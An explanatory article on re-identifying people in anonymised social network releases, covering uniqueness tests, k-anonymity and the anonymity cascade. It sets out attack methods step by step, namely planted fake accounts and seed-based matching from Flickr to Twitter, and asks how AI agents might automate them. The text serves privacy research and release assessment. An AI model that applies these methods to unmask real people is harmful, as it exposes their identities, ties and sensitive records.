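# Re-identifying people in released social network data: what uniqueness tests can and cannot say about AI agents

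## What does it mean to re-identify someone in a released social network?

Re-identification means working out which real person a record without a name describes. In a table of patients, the clues are usually details such as a birth date or postcode. A social network offers another clue, the pattern of ties around a person, which includes how many people they know and which of those people know one another. Researchers, companies and statistical offices have shared such networks for years with the names removed. How safe this is depends on who sees the remaining pattern and what they can learn from it.

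### Nodes, edges and missing names

A social graph consists of *nodes*, one per person, and *edges*, one per tie between two people. Depending on the data, a tie might be a friendship on a website, a phone call or a shared address. Suppose Nadia has ties to four people: her brother Tom, her flatmate Priya, and two colleagues, Leo and Ruth. Her *degree*, the number of people she has ties to, is four. Leo and Ruth also know each other, so they form a *triangle* with Nadia, a group of three people who all know one another. Tom and Priya know each other too, and form a second triangle with her. These five people and the six ties among them make up Nadia's *ego network*. Adding the people one step further out, Leo's wife and Priya's parents, gives her 2-neighbourhood. In general, a *d-neighbourhood* contains everyone within d steps of a person and all the ties among them, so the ego network is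 the 1-neighbourhood.

Before sharing a graph, the data holder normally replaces every name with a random label. This is called *pseudonymisation*. *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks* (Romanini, Lehmann and Kivelä, 2020) also lists the name naïve anonymization. Nadia becomes node 8302, but the node still has her four contacts, who fall into two pairs, and any attributes in the file (facts attached to the nodes, such as age or income). Once shared, the result is a *released graph*, and anyone who knows Nadia's circle well enough can search it for the same pattern of contacts.

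Removing names can also fail in simpler ways. *Social Structure of Facebook Networks* (Traud, Mucha and Porter, 2011) studied friendships at 100 American colleges and universities on a single day in September 2005. The researchers used anonymised files from Facebook and put the data online. Zimmer (2011), in *Facebook Data of 1.2 Million Users from 2005 Released*, downloaded the files and found that every row still contained the user's Facebook ID number, so a simple query to Facebook would identify the person. Within hours the researchers replaced the files with a version that left out the IDs and shuffled the rows. They took that version down a few days later at Facebook's request.

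A commenter under Zimmer's post spotted a weakness that remained even in the corrected files. Majors, high schools and residences appeared only as code numbers, but anyone who can identify one history student learns which code means history, and so learns the major of everyone with that code. The data also stayed in circulation after it was withdrawn. Fifteen years later, de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2026) use eight of these college networks as test cases in *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks*.

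### What people share, and why

There are strong scientific reasons to share network data. Romanini and colleagues point out that other researchers can check a published result only if they have the network it is based on. They can also use the network to study questions its collectors never thought of, and the data sometimes matter more than the original paper.

More recently, researchers have been drawn to networks built from government registers because these leave out almost nobody, whereas a friendship network from a website leaves out anyone who does not use the site. *The anatomy of a population-scale social network* (Bokányi, Heemskerk and Takes, 2022) maps all 17.2 million registered residents of the Netherlands, with about 827 million ties drawn from records of family, household, work, school and next-door neighbours. *Unveiling the Social Fabric* (Cremers, Kohler and colleagues,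 2024) describes a similar network for Denmark, covering roughly 7.2 million people from 2008 to 2021. Researchers can use such data to measure how far rich and poor move in separate circles. *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network* (2023) reports that segregation looks even higher in particular kinds of tie than in the network as a whole. Neither national network is available for public download. Researchers work on the Dutch one inside the secure environment of Statistics Netherlands and access the Danish one through research accounts at Statistics Denmark.

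How much a stranger could learn depends on the kind of data. The college Facebook files listed gender and class year alongside the coded majors, high schools and residences. A separate Facebook dataset from Harvard even included students' political views and romantic tastes, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Harvard Researchers Accused of Breaching Students' Privacy*. The researchers took some steps to protect the students, but *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, recounts that others identified the college within days of the release. The dataset has since gone offline.

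In phone records, an edge is a call or a text. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*: a person under a random label receives a text, replies two minutes later, and 22 minutes after that calls someone else for 124 seconds. The record doesn't include what was said or written, but earlier studies that Creţu and colleagues cite have used interaction data like this to predict a person's partner, wealth and personality. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016) also concludes that phone records support sensitive inferences, and Bownds (2016), summarising that study, mentions a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an abortion and a plan to buy an automatic rifle. Such inferences rely on knowing whose number was at the other end. In a released graph, a clinic has a random label too, so the attacker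 must identify it first, although this may be easy if much of a town calls it.

Bluetooth data record who was physically close to whom. *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that gave more than 700 first-year students phones that scanned for one another every five minutes. The researchers released four weeks of the results, nearly 5.5 million records, together with calls, texts, Facebook ties and gender. A small part of the proximity network stays active overnight because some students share a home or have adjacent rooms, so the file also shows who sleeps near whom. The researchers withheld location traces and calendar dates, and waited several years before publishing. They call a guarantee against re-identification "virtually impossible" for data this rich if the data are to stay useful, but they judge that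 nobody is reasonably likely to re-identify the students in the reduced file. That judgement rests largely on what information outsiders can get. Danish addresses and phone numbers, for instance, are public by default, which is one reason the researchers withheld the location traces.

Register networks can contain especially sensitive information. In the Dutch data, people who live in the same jail or care home count as one household. Danish researchers can link each node to records of income, hospital treatment and prescriptions, and some of these registers go back decades.

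### Three kinds of disclosure

*Identity disclosure* happens when an attacker learns which person a node represents, for example that node 8302 is Nadia. The attacker can then link everything attached to that node to her, so the harm depends on what else is in the file. Identifying one person can also lead to identifying others. Romanini and colleagues describe a person who recognises their own ego network in a released graph and then uses it to identify their friends.

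*Attribute disclosure* means learning a fact about Nadia, which does not require finding her node. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) notes that it can occur whenever people share the same value. Suppose an attacker can only narrow Nadia down to three nodes, and all three have a prescription for the same drug. The attacker then knows about her prescription without knowing which node is hers. A person's friends can also reveal facts about them. The survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives the example of someone who probably studies computer science because more than half of their friends do. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) describes a study that recovered hidden values such as gender and religion from public friendships and group memberships, and says that preventing this sort of leak may be more important than preventing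 re-identification.

The two surveys disagree about one case, in which an attacker learns only that Nadia is somewhere in the dataset. The 2020 survey calls this identity disclosure, and the 2015 survey calls it attribute disclosure. The 2015 choice seems better, because being in a network of one clinic's patients, for example, is a fact about her even if nobody finds her node.

*Link disclosure* means learning that two people have a tie. Sometimes the tie is the secret, as with a journalist and a source. An attacker who has identified both nodes can simply look, but a tie missing from the released graph can also be guessed. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Graph Machine Learning from Data to Computation*, describe a model that combines clues, such as belonging to the same community or having a close friend in common. Each clue *l* gets a strength λ*ₗ* between 0 and 1,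 and a further term λ₀ covers reasons nobody has modelled. The probability of a tie is then

P(tie) = 1 − (1 − λ₀)(1 − λ₁)…(1 − λ*ₙ*).

With λ₀ = 0.1, a shared community worth 0.3 and a common close friend worth 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 69%. It treats the clues as independent, but they overlap a good deal because people in one community tend to have friends in common, so a figure like this may well be too high.

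### What the attacker has to do

The attacker begins with a released graph in which everybody is anonymous. The attacker also has *outside data*, which is anything they know or can collect about people apart from the released graph. Researchers also call this "auxiliary data" or "background knowledge". It might be a friend list on another website, the call log on the target's own phone, or what a colleague knows. The attacker then links the names in the outside data to the secrets in the released graph.

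Say the attacker knows that Nadia has four contacts, and 300 nodes in the released graph have degree four. Knowing that her contacts fall into two pairs cuts the 300 down to two. The attacker then has 50% confidence in either candidate, as Fu and colleagues put it in a similar example. If the attacker also knows that Ruth has unusually many contacts, about sixty, only one of the two may fit.

All of this assumes that Nadia is in the file and that the outside data agree with it, which they often don't fully. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a Facebook network of one city, where users add and drop friends after the snapshot, keep fake accounts, or move away without updating their location. For workplaces with more than 100 employees, the Danish register lists include only a random sample of the ties between colleagues, so somebody who knows Nadia's whole department cannot tell which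 of those ties the file contains. The outside data can also be incomplete. A person holding Nadia's phone sees her calls to Leo and Ruth, but not the calls between Leo and Ruth, and Creţu and colleagues design their attack around that limit.

Attackers make mistakes, so measuring their success takes two numbers. *Precision* is the share of an attacker's identifications that are right, and *recall* is the share of all targets the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose there are ten targets. A cautious attacker names a node for only five of them and gets four right, for a precision of 80% (4 out of 5) and a recall of 40% (4 out of 10). A bolder attacker names a node for all ten and gets five right, so precision and recall are both 50%. The bolder attacker has exposed one more person, but has also matched five people to someone else's records instead of one. A blackmailer would probably prefer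 the cautious method, because a threat based on the wrong person's records is worthless and an attacker can seldom check which guesses are right.

Until recently, a person with some skill and a lot of patience had to collect outside data, write the matching code and check the candidates. An AI agent is a language model that searches, runs code and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. It could in principle collect the data as well as match it.

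Data holders who want to know whether a graph is safe to release often measure its *uniqueness*, the share of people in it whose surrounding structure, under a stated definition, matches nobody else's. They can compute this from the graph alone, without knowing who might attack it. Risk is harder to determine from the released data alone. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) observes that an attribute has no intrinsic level of linkage risk, because the risk depends on what other information is available and on how common the attribute is in the population. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* takes much the same view of laboratory results. It says the risk depends on what somebody knew before publication, what the publication adds, and what they can realistically infer from the two together. A released graph has the same uniqueness score whether the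 person studying it is a curious colleague of someone in it or somebody with an agent that can spend a week gathering friend lists. Can the score still set an upper limit on what the agent could infer?

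## How do uniqueness tests work, and what do they find?

A uniqueness score depends on the rule for when two people in a released graph count as alike, and that rule represents what an attacker knows. For example, if two people count as alike when they have the same number of contacts (their degree), the score is the share of people an attacker could pick out from that number alone.

The same rules can serve as standards for a release. A graph is *k-anonymous* under a rule if everyone in it matches at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows only what the rule covers then has at least k candidates and at most a 1 in k chance of choosing the right one. Liu and Terzi, in *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs*, applied this idea to degree. In a *k-degree anonymous* graph, everyone has the same degree as at least k − 1 others. Zhou and Pei (2008), in *Preserving Privacy in Social Networks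 Against Neighborhood Attacks*, considered an attacker who also knows which of the target's contacts know one another. Their example is Ada, who has two close friends who know each other and two who don't. Nobody else in her small network has that pattern, so an attacker who knows it can find her node. The corresponding standard, *k-neighbourhood anonymity*, requires everyone to share their whole pattern with at least k − 1 others.

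### When do two neighbourhoods match?

Degrees can be compared by counting, but two patterns of ties match only if their graphs are *isomorphic*, meaning that their nodes can be paired one to one so that two nodes in the first graph have a tie exactly when their partners in the second do. Anyone whose four contacts form two pairs has a neighbourhood isomorphic to Nadia's, whatever the labels on the nodes. Suppose Omar also has four contacts with two ties among them, but both ties involve the same contact, Sara. His neighbourhood is not isomorphic to Nadia's, because Sara knows two of his other contacts and each of Nadia's contacts knows only one of the others.

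Romanini and colleagues define a person's neighbourhood as the contacts and the ties among them. They leave out the person in the middle, which makes no difference to the matching, since that person has a tie to everybody else in the ego network. For a person v, let O(v) be the number of people in the graph, including v, whose neighbourhoods are isomorphic to v's. Then v is unique if O(v) = 1, and the uniqueness of the graph is

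U = (number of people with O(v) = 1) ÷ (number of people in the graph).

A score of 0 means everyone has at least one match, which is k-neighbourhood anonymity with k = 2. A score of 1 means nobody has a match.

### A graph of seven people

A small graph shows how much a uniqueness test's result depends on the rule. It has seven people, A to G, and seven ties. A, B and C all know each other, D knows C, E and F, and F also knows G.

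| Person | Degree | Ego network | Others within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | two contacts, who know each other | B, C, D |
| B | 2 | two contacts, who know each other | A, C, D |
| C | 3 | three contacts, two of whom know each other | everyone except G |
| D | 3 | three contacts, none of whom know each other | everyone |
| E | 1 | one contact | C, D, F |
| F | 2 | two contacts, who don't know each other | C, D, E, G |
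| G | 1 | one contact | D, F |
| **Unique** | nobody | C, D, F | C, D, E, F, G |

E and G have one contact each, A, B and F have two, and C and D have three. Nobody has a unique degree, so the graph is 2-degree anonymous. But an attacker who knows ego networks can identify C, D and F. C differs from D because two of C's contacts know each other, and F differs from A and B because F's contacts don't. Uniqueness at one step is therefore 3/7, or 43%.

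Suppose the attacker knows the target's whole 2-neighbourhood. E and G now look different, because E's only contact, D, knows two other people, while G's only contact, F, knows just one. That raises uniqueness to 5/7, or 71%. A and B still match, and they would match however large a neighbourhood the attacker knew.

### Why the score jumps

The people in this graph have two ties each on average. Romanini and colleagues examined how uniqueness changes as people have more ties and as networks grow. For the journal version of their paper (2021), they generated networks of 100 to 20,000 people from four standard random models, with average degrees from 1 to 100. The Erdős–Rényi model gives every pair of people the same chance of a tie. In the Barabási–Albert model, people join one at a time and tend to form ties with those who already have many. The Watts–Strogatz model starts with a ring where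 everyone knows the people nearest to them, then redirects some ties at random. The random geometric graph scatters people over a surface and links some of those who land close together. The last two models produce many triangles, as real friendships do.

In all four, almost everyone or almost no one was unique in most networks. Networks with a mix of unique and non-unique people occurred only in a narrow range of average degrees, about 2 to 30 in the Watts–Strogatz and Barabási–Albert networks.

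The number of possible patterns helps explain the jump. Two contacts allow only two patterns, because they either know each other or don't. Four contacts allow 11 patterns, six allow 156, and ten allow about 12 million. If 20,000 people have three or four contacts each, nearly all of them must share a pattern with someone. If they have ten each, there are hundreds of times more patterns than people. Some patterns are much more common than others, so matches still occur, but a few extra ties per person make them much less likely.

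People are identifiable mostly because of the ties among their contacts. If none of a person's contacts know one another, the pattern shows only how many contacts the person has (their degree), and degree identifies very few people. Romanini and colleagues also tested 30 real networks, and in 28 of them degree alone singled out 3% of people or fewer.

In a purely random network, the chance that any of a person's contacts know one another depends on the network's size. Someone with k contacts has m = k(k − 1)/2 pairs of contacts. If each pair has a tie with probability p, the chance of at least one tie among them is

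1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

A person's ten contacts make 45 pairs. In a random network of 1,000 people with an average degree of ten, the probability that any two people are linked is about 1%, so the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs is linked is about 36%. With 10,000 people, the probability falls to about 0.1% and the chance to about 4%. Real people's friends often know each other, however large the network is, so large networks are less safe than the random model suggests. For the Facebook network of the University of Illinois, with 30,809 people, the purely random model predicts a uniqueness of 13%, but the real figure is 92%.

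### The rule of ten and its exceptions

Romanini and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from the models and the real networks that uniqueness is a serious problem if the average degree is much higher than 10, and hardly a problem if it is much lower. *Network Structure & Privacy* (Romanini, 2025) still presents the rule to privacy engineers, as "Average degree > 10: danger!"

In the published figures, 13 of the 18 real networks with an average degree above 10 have a uniqueness above 75%, and the other five are all below 45%. Only one of the 12 networks with an average degree below 10 has a uniqueness above 50%. Using an average degree of 10 as the cutoff for guessing whether most people in a network are unique would therefore give the right answer for 24 of the 30. The change from low to high uniqueness is also less sharp than in the models, since nine of the 30 networks have scores between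 20% and 80%.

Averages can mislead when a few people have a huge number of ties. *A systematic comparison of measures for publishing k-anonymous social network data* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2024) lists the median degree of many of the same networks, and these medians explain the most striking exceptions.

| Network | People | Average degree | Median degree | Unique ego networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
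| Brightkite, a location-sharing site | 58,228 | 7.4 | 2 | 16% |
| Physicians | 241 | 7.7 | 7 | 63% |
| Adolescent health survey | 2,539 | 8.2 | 8 | 33% |
| Slashdot, a technology news site | 79,116 | 11.8 | 2 | 12% |
| Copenhagen students on Facebook | 800 | 16.1 | 13 | 81% |
| Reed College on Facebook | 963 | 39.1 | 29 | 91% |
| The Marker Cafe, an Israeli social network | 69,413 | 47.4 | 6 | 42% |
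| Boston University on Facebook | 19,700 | 64.7 | 51 | 89% |

On Slashdot, at least half of the users have no more than two contacts. One contact allows a single pattern and two contacts allow two, so at most three of these roughly 40,000 people can be unique. Members of the Marker Cafe have far more contacts on average than those of Reed College, but one member has 8,930 and half have six or fewer. Circles of one to six contacts allow only 208 patterns, so almost none of that half can be unique. The overall score is 42%, so more than 80% of the members with seven or more contacts must be unique. A middling score can therefore be an average of two groups with very different levels of exposure.

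The physicians are an exception in the other direction. There are only 241 of them, and seven contacts already allow 1,044 patterns.

Romanini and colleagues also compared each real network with a shuffled one in which everyone keeps the same number of ties. After shuffling, 39% of people are unique in the Marker Cafe network and 10% in Slashdot. Both figures are close to the real ones, which supports the explanation that uneven degrees make people unique. In the adolescent health survey, uniqueness falls from 33% to less than 1%, because shuffling destroys most of the triangles. A data holder who looks only at degrees could therefore badly underestimate uniqueness. Even a low percentage can mean many people, since 12% of Slashdot's users is more than 9,000.

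### Looking two steps out

The rule of ten concerns attackers who know only a person's ego network. *The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks* (De Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2023) extended the test to any distance d, as *d-k-anonymity*. Two people are equivalent at distance d if an isomorphism between their d-neighbourhoods maps one person to the other. This mapping is required because two people can have the same neighbourhood but different places in it. In the seven-person graph, C, D, E and F can each reach everyone within three steps, so all four have the whole graph as their 3-neighbourhood and only their positions in it distinguish them.

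In a set of real networks that included a few biological ones, going from one step to two made another 24 nodes in every 100 unique, on average. The number of unique nodes more than doubled in 12 of 26 networks. The largest rise was in the adolescent health survey, from about a third of the participants to nearly all of them. Going from two steps to five added only 4 more nodes in every 100, on average. In the random models, almost every node was unique at two steps once the average degree passed about five, so a network that looks safe under the rule of ten may offer little protection against an attacker who knows more.

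An attacker who narrows a person down to two candidates has learned a lot, but a test that counts only unique people misses this. De Jong and colleagues therefore also counted everyone with five candidates or fewer. This raised the figures by only 0.05 to 0.08 on average, although in one network the rise was 0.33. In most of these networks, then, people who are not unique tend to have more than five candidates.

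Few attackers would know a full 2-neighbourhood. Zhou and Pei limited their method to direct contacts partly because a 2-neighbourhood can include so many people. At Reed College, the average distance between two students was about 2.5 steps, so a student's 2-neighbourhood covered a large part of the college. However, *Resisting Structural Re-identification in Anonymized Social Networks* cites research on communication within organisations suggesting that most people are aware of others up to about two steps away. Awareness of some ties at that distance falls far short of knowing them all, so the two-step score is best read as the result for an unusually well-informed attacker.

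### The anonymity cascade

An attacker can get most of the same benefit from much less information. De Jong and colleagues call their test for this the *anonymity cascade*. It assumes that the attacker knows the target's ego network, the ego network of one of the target's contacts, and the fact that the two know each other. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find everyone with a unique ego network.
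2. For each of them, look through their contacts for anyone whose ego network differs from those of all the other contacts. Mark these people as identified.
3. Repeat step 2 from the newly identified people until it finds nobody new.

In the seven-person graph, the cascade starts with C, D and F. An attacker looking for E knows that E has one contact, which is also true of G. If the attacker also knows that this contact is D, only E fits, because D's other contacts, C and F, each have more than one. In the same way, knowing that G's contact is F identifies G. A and B are both contacts of C, but their ego networks are the same, so the attacker can't tell them apart. E and G have no other contacts, so the cascade stops after one round with five of the seven people identified.

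After one round, the people identified are the same five as in the two-step test. De Jong and colleagues prove that anyone identified in the first round must also be unique at two steps, so one round can never give a higher score than the two-step test. In practice the scores are close, differing by 0.09 on average. One round at least doubled the share of unique nodes in 19 of 36 real networks, and raised it from 33% to 83% in the adolescent health survey. In most of the real networks, later rounds identified far fewer people than the first.

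The cascade is also much faster to compute than a full two-step test. For a YouTube network of 3.2 million people, checking the ego networks took 13 minutes. The first round of the cascade added about half a minute, whereas extending the test to two steps added more than a week.

### Twins

A and B are *twins*, which means that they have exactly the same contacts apart from each other. Swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so no test of structure can tell them apart, even one that uses the whole graph. Twins don't have to know each other. For example, two people whose only contact is the same third person are also twins.

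Twins, which are nodes with the same neighbors, make up 80% of the nodes in a Twitter network that de Jong and colleagues tested, but only about 1% in the Reed College network. A uniqueness test counts all twins as safe, but an attacker can still learn about their ties. For example, if A and B are twins that both have a tie to C, an attacker who has narrowed a target down to A or B knows that the target has a tie to C, even without knowing which node is the target's.

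Hay and colleagues give a way to calculate how much an attacker learns about a tie. They list the candidates for each of the two people and find the share of possible candidate pairs that have a tie. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether A knows C. Without any information about them, the best estimate is the overall density of the graph, which is 33% because seven of the 21 possible pairs have a tie. If the attacker knows only degrees, A could be A, B or F, and C could be C or D. Three of these six pairs have a tie, so the estimate rises to 50%. If the attacker knows ego networks, A could still be A or B, but C can only be C. Both pairs have a tie, so the attacker can be certain that A knows C (link disclosure) without identifying A.

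To account for this, de Jong and colleagues call someone *twin-unique* if they are unique or if all their candidates are twins of one another. In the seven-person graph, everybody is twin-unique at two steps. Across the real networks, counting twin-unique nodes raised the two-step score by a further 0.18 on average, and by 0.69 in the Twitter network. At one step the rise never exceeded 0.04, because unrelated sets of twins often have the same simple ego network.

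### Reach matters more than detail

Everyone's ego network is a lot to know exactly, so it is worth asking which parts of that knowledge matter most. In their 2024 comparison, de Jong and colleagues tested six rules on 32 networks. Four of them look only at the ego network, in increasing detail:

- the number of contacts
- the number of contacts and the number of ties among them
- how many ties each person in the ego network has to others in it
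- the complete pattern.

Each rule in this list is *stricter* than the one before, meaning that any two people who match under it also match under the earlier ones. A stricter rule can therefore never give a lower uniqueness score.

The fifth rule, from Hay and colleagues, uses the total degree of each of the target's contacts, including ties to people the target doesn't know, but not which contacts know one another. It includes a little information from outside the ego network but omits most of the detail inside it, so it is neither stricter nor less strict than the complete pattern. The sixth rule combines the fifth with the complete pattern.

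In the seven-person graph, knowing the degrees of a person's contacts identifies five people, while knowing the complete ego network identifies three. C's contacts have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, D's have 1, 2 and 3, and F's have 1 and 3. E's only contact has a degree of 3, and G's only contact has a degree of 2. Each of these lists is unique, but A and B both have contacts with degrees of 2 and 3, so they match.

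In the real networks too, the contacts' degrees often identified more people than the complete ego network did, and adding the ego network to the degrees rarely identified many more. The number of contacts alone identified very few people, but adding the number of ties among them raised uniqueness sharply, in some networks almost to the level of the complete ego network. *Utility-aware Social Network Anonymization using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) uses these two counts as its test, which would treat Nadia and Omar as a match.

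De Jong and colleagues also started the cascade from the very few people with unique degrees. A single round still identified many more people, especially when the attacker knew the degrees of contacts.

These results matter for data holders because partial knowledge of a wider neighborhood may well be easier to get than a complete ego network. For example, many social websites show a friend count on each profile even when they hide the friend list. These counts are useful only to the extent that they match the released graph, but an attacker who has them doesn't need to know which of the target's contacts know each other. A low uniqueness score for complete ego networks does not rule out this sort of attack.

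### What the tests assume

All of these tests assume that the attacker's knowledge is exactly right. Zhou and Pei called this a strong assumption, but defended it by arguing that a graph that is safe from someone who knows the whole neighbourhood is also safe from someone who knows only part of it. That is true as long as the part is correct. An attacker who is wrong about a tie may find no match or the wrong person. Suppose E and F become friends after the data holder collects the seven-person graph. An attacker who learns of the new friendship now believes that D has three contacts, two of whom know each other. Only C fits that description in the released graph, so the attacker would be completely confident that C's node is D's. Fuzzy k-anonymity relaxes the assumption of exact knowledge by also counting near matches.

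Uniqueness tests compare people within one snapshot of the network, as though the attacker's information came from the same day. An old snapshot makes matching harder. But a second release of the same network could make it easier, because the attacker could then look for someone who gained three contacts in a year, and a test on either snapshot alone would not measure that risk.

Most of the tests also consider only the ties. De Jong and colleagues removed the direction, strength and timing of ties before testing their real networks. Romanini and colleagues used graphs without any facts about the people in them, and warn that a data holder whose file contains such facts should include them in the calculation. Zhou and Pei's original method allowed for labels such as a person's occupation. Labels can distinguish people whom structure alone cannot. If the file gives A's age as 34 and B's as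 61, anyone who knows the target's age can tell which of the two is the target.

Finally, the tests assume that the target is in the data. Romanini and colleagues write that an attacker who knows a unique neighbourhood can identify its owner with absolute certainty, but this is true only if the attacker also knows that the owner is in the graph. Suppose someone is looking for Hanna, who has three contacts who don't know one another. D is the only match in the seven-person graph, but if Hanna isn't one of the seven, D is somebody else. This is a particular problem when a graph covers only a sample of a population, because a pattern that is unique in the sample may be common outside it.

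## How have people been re-identified from network structure?

Few attackers have the exact knowledge that uniqueness tests assume, so researchers who re-identified people from network structure used other information. Some planted a pattern in the network. Others used a second network that shared some members, or a week of somebody's phone records. Most tested their attacks on networks where they already had the right answers. In one case, a contest in 2010 and 2011, the attackers worked on a graph that somebody else had released with the identities hidden.

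### Planting a pattern

*Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* (Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg, 2007) describes an attacker who opens a few accounts before the data holder releases the network, links them to one another at random, and connects each target to a different combination of them. Suppose accounts 1 and 4 add Nadia as a friend, and no other outsider is tied to exactly those two of the attacker's accounts. If the attacker can find the accounts in the released graph, they can then identify Nadia. After finding two targets this way, the attacker can see whether they are connected (link disclosure).

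To make the accounts easy to find, the attacker links them in a chain, decides at random, with even odds, whether to link each remaining pair, and records each account's degree. After the graph is released, the attacker starts from every node that has the first account's degree. From each of these, the attacker looks for contacts with the second account's degree, then for contacts of those with the third account's degree and the right ties to the earlier two, and continues this way through the remaining accounts. Most wrong starting nodes lead to no further matches almost immediately. In one set of tests, about 70,000 nodes had the right degree for the first account, and the whole search took only about 90,000 steps.

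The researchers simulated the attack on the friendship network of LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million users, after removing the usernames. The attack usually worked with seven planted accounts. When each had between 20 and 60 ties to other users, they exposed 70 targets on average, revealing which of the 2,415 possible ties among those targets existed. The attacker's only outside data was a record of the planted accounts, and the researchers could check the result because they had planted the accounts themselves. The group was recognisable because of how many ties each planted account had in total. The ties among the seven accounts weren't distinctive on their own, since all 734 patterns that seven accounts in a chain can form already occurred somewhere on LiveJournal.

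Ordinary users can do something similar without planting anything. Three or four friends who pool what they know about their contacts can often find themselves in the released graph. They can then identify anyone whose set of ties to the group is unique, though this usually exposes only a few of their friends.

Researchers disagree about whether a data holder could catch the planted accounts. Backstrom and colleagues think it would be hard, because close-knit groups of seven are common on LiveJournal. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, reply that real users have no reason to add an unknown account back, so the fake accounts would have many outgoing ties and no incoming ones. They searched a later copy of the LiveJournal network and found no chain of seven users with this pattern. Their objection seems right for sites that record who added whom, but it would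 be weaker if a few unsuspecting users added the fake accounts back. Narayanan and Shmatikov also point out that fake accounts are far harder to create in a phone network than on a website.

*On the (k,ℓ)-multiset anonymity measure for social graphs* (2025) discusses a version of k-anonymity in which two people match if they have the same pattern of connections to accounts the attacker has planted. Someone's anonymity then depends on where those accounts are, so the data holder can't work it out from an ordinary uniqueness score.

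### Spreading outward from a few known people

Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted an attack that would work on a large scale without thousands of fake accounts. Their attacker has a second network, with names, that includes some of the same people as the released graph. The attack starts from a few *seeds*, people the attacker has already identified in both networks, and works outward through their connections.

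An attacker can get seeds in many ways. An attacker who belongs to the network knows their own contacts, and could also pay a few users for information or take the call log from a stolen phone. The paper also describes a way to find seeds from structure. Suppose the attacker knows four people who all know one another, how many contacts each person has, and how many contacts each pair shares. The attacker searches the released graph for groups of four with roughly those numbers, and accepts a match only if exactly one group fits.

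From there the matches spread as follows:

1. Pick a person in the outside data who has no match yet, such as Nadia.
2. For every unmatched node in the released graph, count how many of its contacts are matches for Nadia's contacts.
3. Divide each count by the square root of the node's degree. Otherwise, people with thousands of contacts would score well against almost anyone.
4. Take the best score, subtract the second best, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how much they vary. If the result is below a set threshold, leave Nadia unmatched for now.
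5. Repeat the comparison in reverse, looking for the best match in the outside data for the node just found. Keep the match only if this leads back to Nadia.
6. Go on to the next person, using the new match as further evidence. Return to earlier matches too, because the first ones rest on few contacts and are more often wrong.

Where ties have a direction, as on Twitter, the attacker scores incoming and outgoing ties separately and adds the two scores.

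Suppose the attacker is trying to match Nadia and has already matched Tom, Leo and Ruth, but not Priya. Node 8302 has ties to all three of their nodes and a degree of 4, so it scores 3 ÷ √4, or 1.5. Node 517 has ties to two of them and a degree of 16, so it scores 2 ÷ √16, or 0.5. If one other node also scores 0.5 and two more score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.55, and 8302 leads by about 1.8 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would accept 8302 as Nadia's node. If node 517 instead had ties to all three and a degree of 5, it would score 1.34, the lead would fall to about 0.25, and the attacker would leave Nadia unmatched.

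This procedure can work even if Nadia's ego network is not unique, because the attacker knows who some of her contacts are. A uniqueness test uses only the pattern her contacts form. Hundreds of people may have four contacts who fall into two pairs, but perhaps only one of them knows Tom, Leo and Ruth. Even someone with a very ordinary ego network, in which the contacts are all strangers to one another, can be the only person who knows those three.

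The same feature makes the method tolerant of errors. An exact test would fail if the released graph lacked Nadia's tie to Priya. With this method, the missing tie only lowers her node's score, and the match still holds as long as no other node comes close. Twins are still safe from a confident match because they get identical scores, so the lead is zero. Unlike the anonymity cascade, the attack can use anyone the attacker has identified as a seed, even someone whose structure isn't unique.

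### From Flickr to Twitter

Narayanan and Shmatikov tried the attack on two real networks they had collected in 2007 and 2008. They treated Twitter, with 224,000 users and 8.5 million ties, as the released graph and hid its names from the algorithm. They used Flickr, a photo-sharing site with 3.3 million users and 53 million ties, as the outside data.

To check the results, the researchers needed people they could recognise on both sites by other means. They looked for accounts with identical usernames or real names, giving more weight to rare names because two accounts called "joe" probably belong to different people. This produced about 27,000 pairs, and a manual check of a sample put the error rate well under 5%. For the main experiment, they chose 150 of these name-matched pairs as seeds, all with at least 80 ties on Flickr. They tested the structural search for seeds separately, on LiveJournal.

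The algorithm matched 30.8% of the verifiable users correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left 57% unmatched. The paper summarizes this by saying that a third of verifiable users can be re-identified with a 12% error rate. These percentages give more weight to people with more ties, so the algorithm did not necessarily find 31 of every 100 people. The 12% is a share of all verifiable users, including those left unmatched. On the same weighted basis, about 28% of the matches the algorithm made were wrong, so its precision was about 72% and its recall about 31%.

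In 41% of the wrong matches, the algorithm chose a direct contact of the right person, and in 55% it chose somebody who reported the same country or US state. An attacker could learn something from such a mistake, or correct it by looking more closely. But people who use the same distinctive name on two sites may be unusually active online, and Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that the attack may work less well on everybody else.

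The outside data was poor, since less than 15% of the ties overlapped for users on both sites. Most of a person's contacts on the photo site in 2008 were not people they followed on Twitter, yet the few ties in common were often enough to re-identify them.

The attack needs enough seeds to work. In a separate experiment, the researchers took two overlapping pieces of a real network, each with over 100,000 people, 40% of whom also appeared in the other piece. They then deleted a third of the ties from each copy at random. With too few seeds, the matches stopped spreading after at most a few dozen correct ones, but with enough seeds they spread through much of the overlap, and adding more made little difference. The change came between roughly 15 and 45 seeds, although the researchers caution that the number depends heavily on the network and on who the seeds are. An attacker can keep collecting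 seeds until the matches spread widely. Deleting more ties reduced the share of people re-identified but did not stop the spread.

### The Kaggle contest

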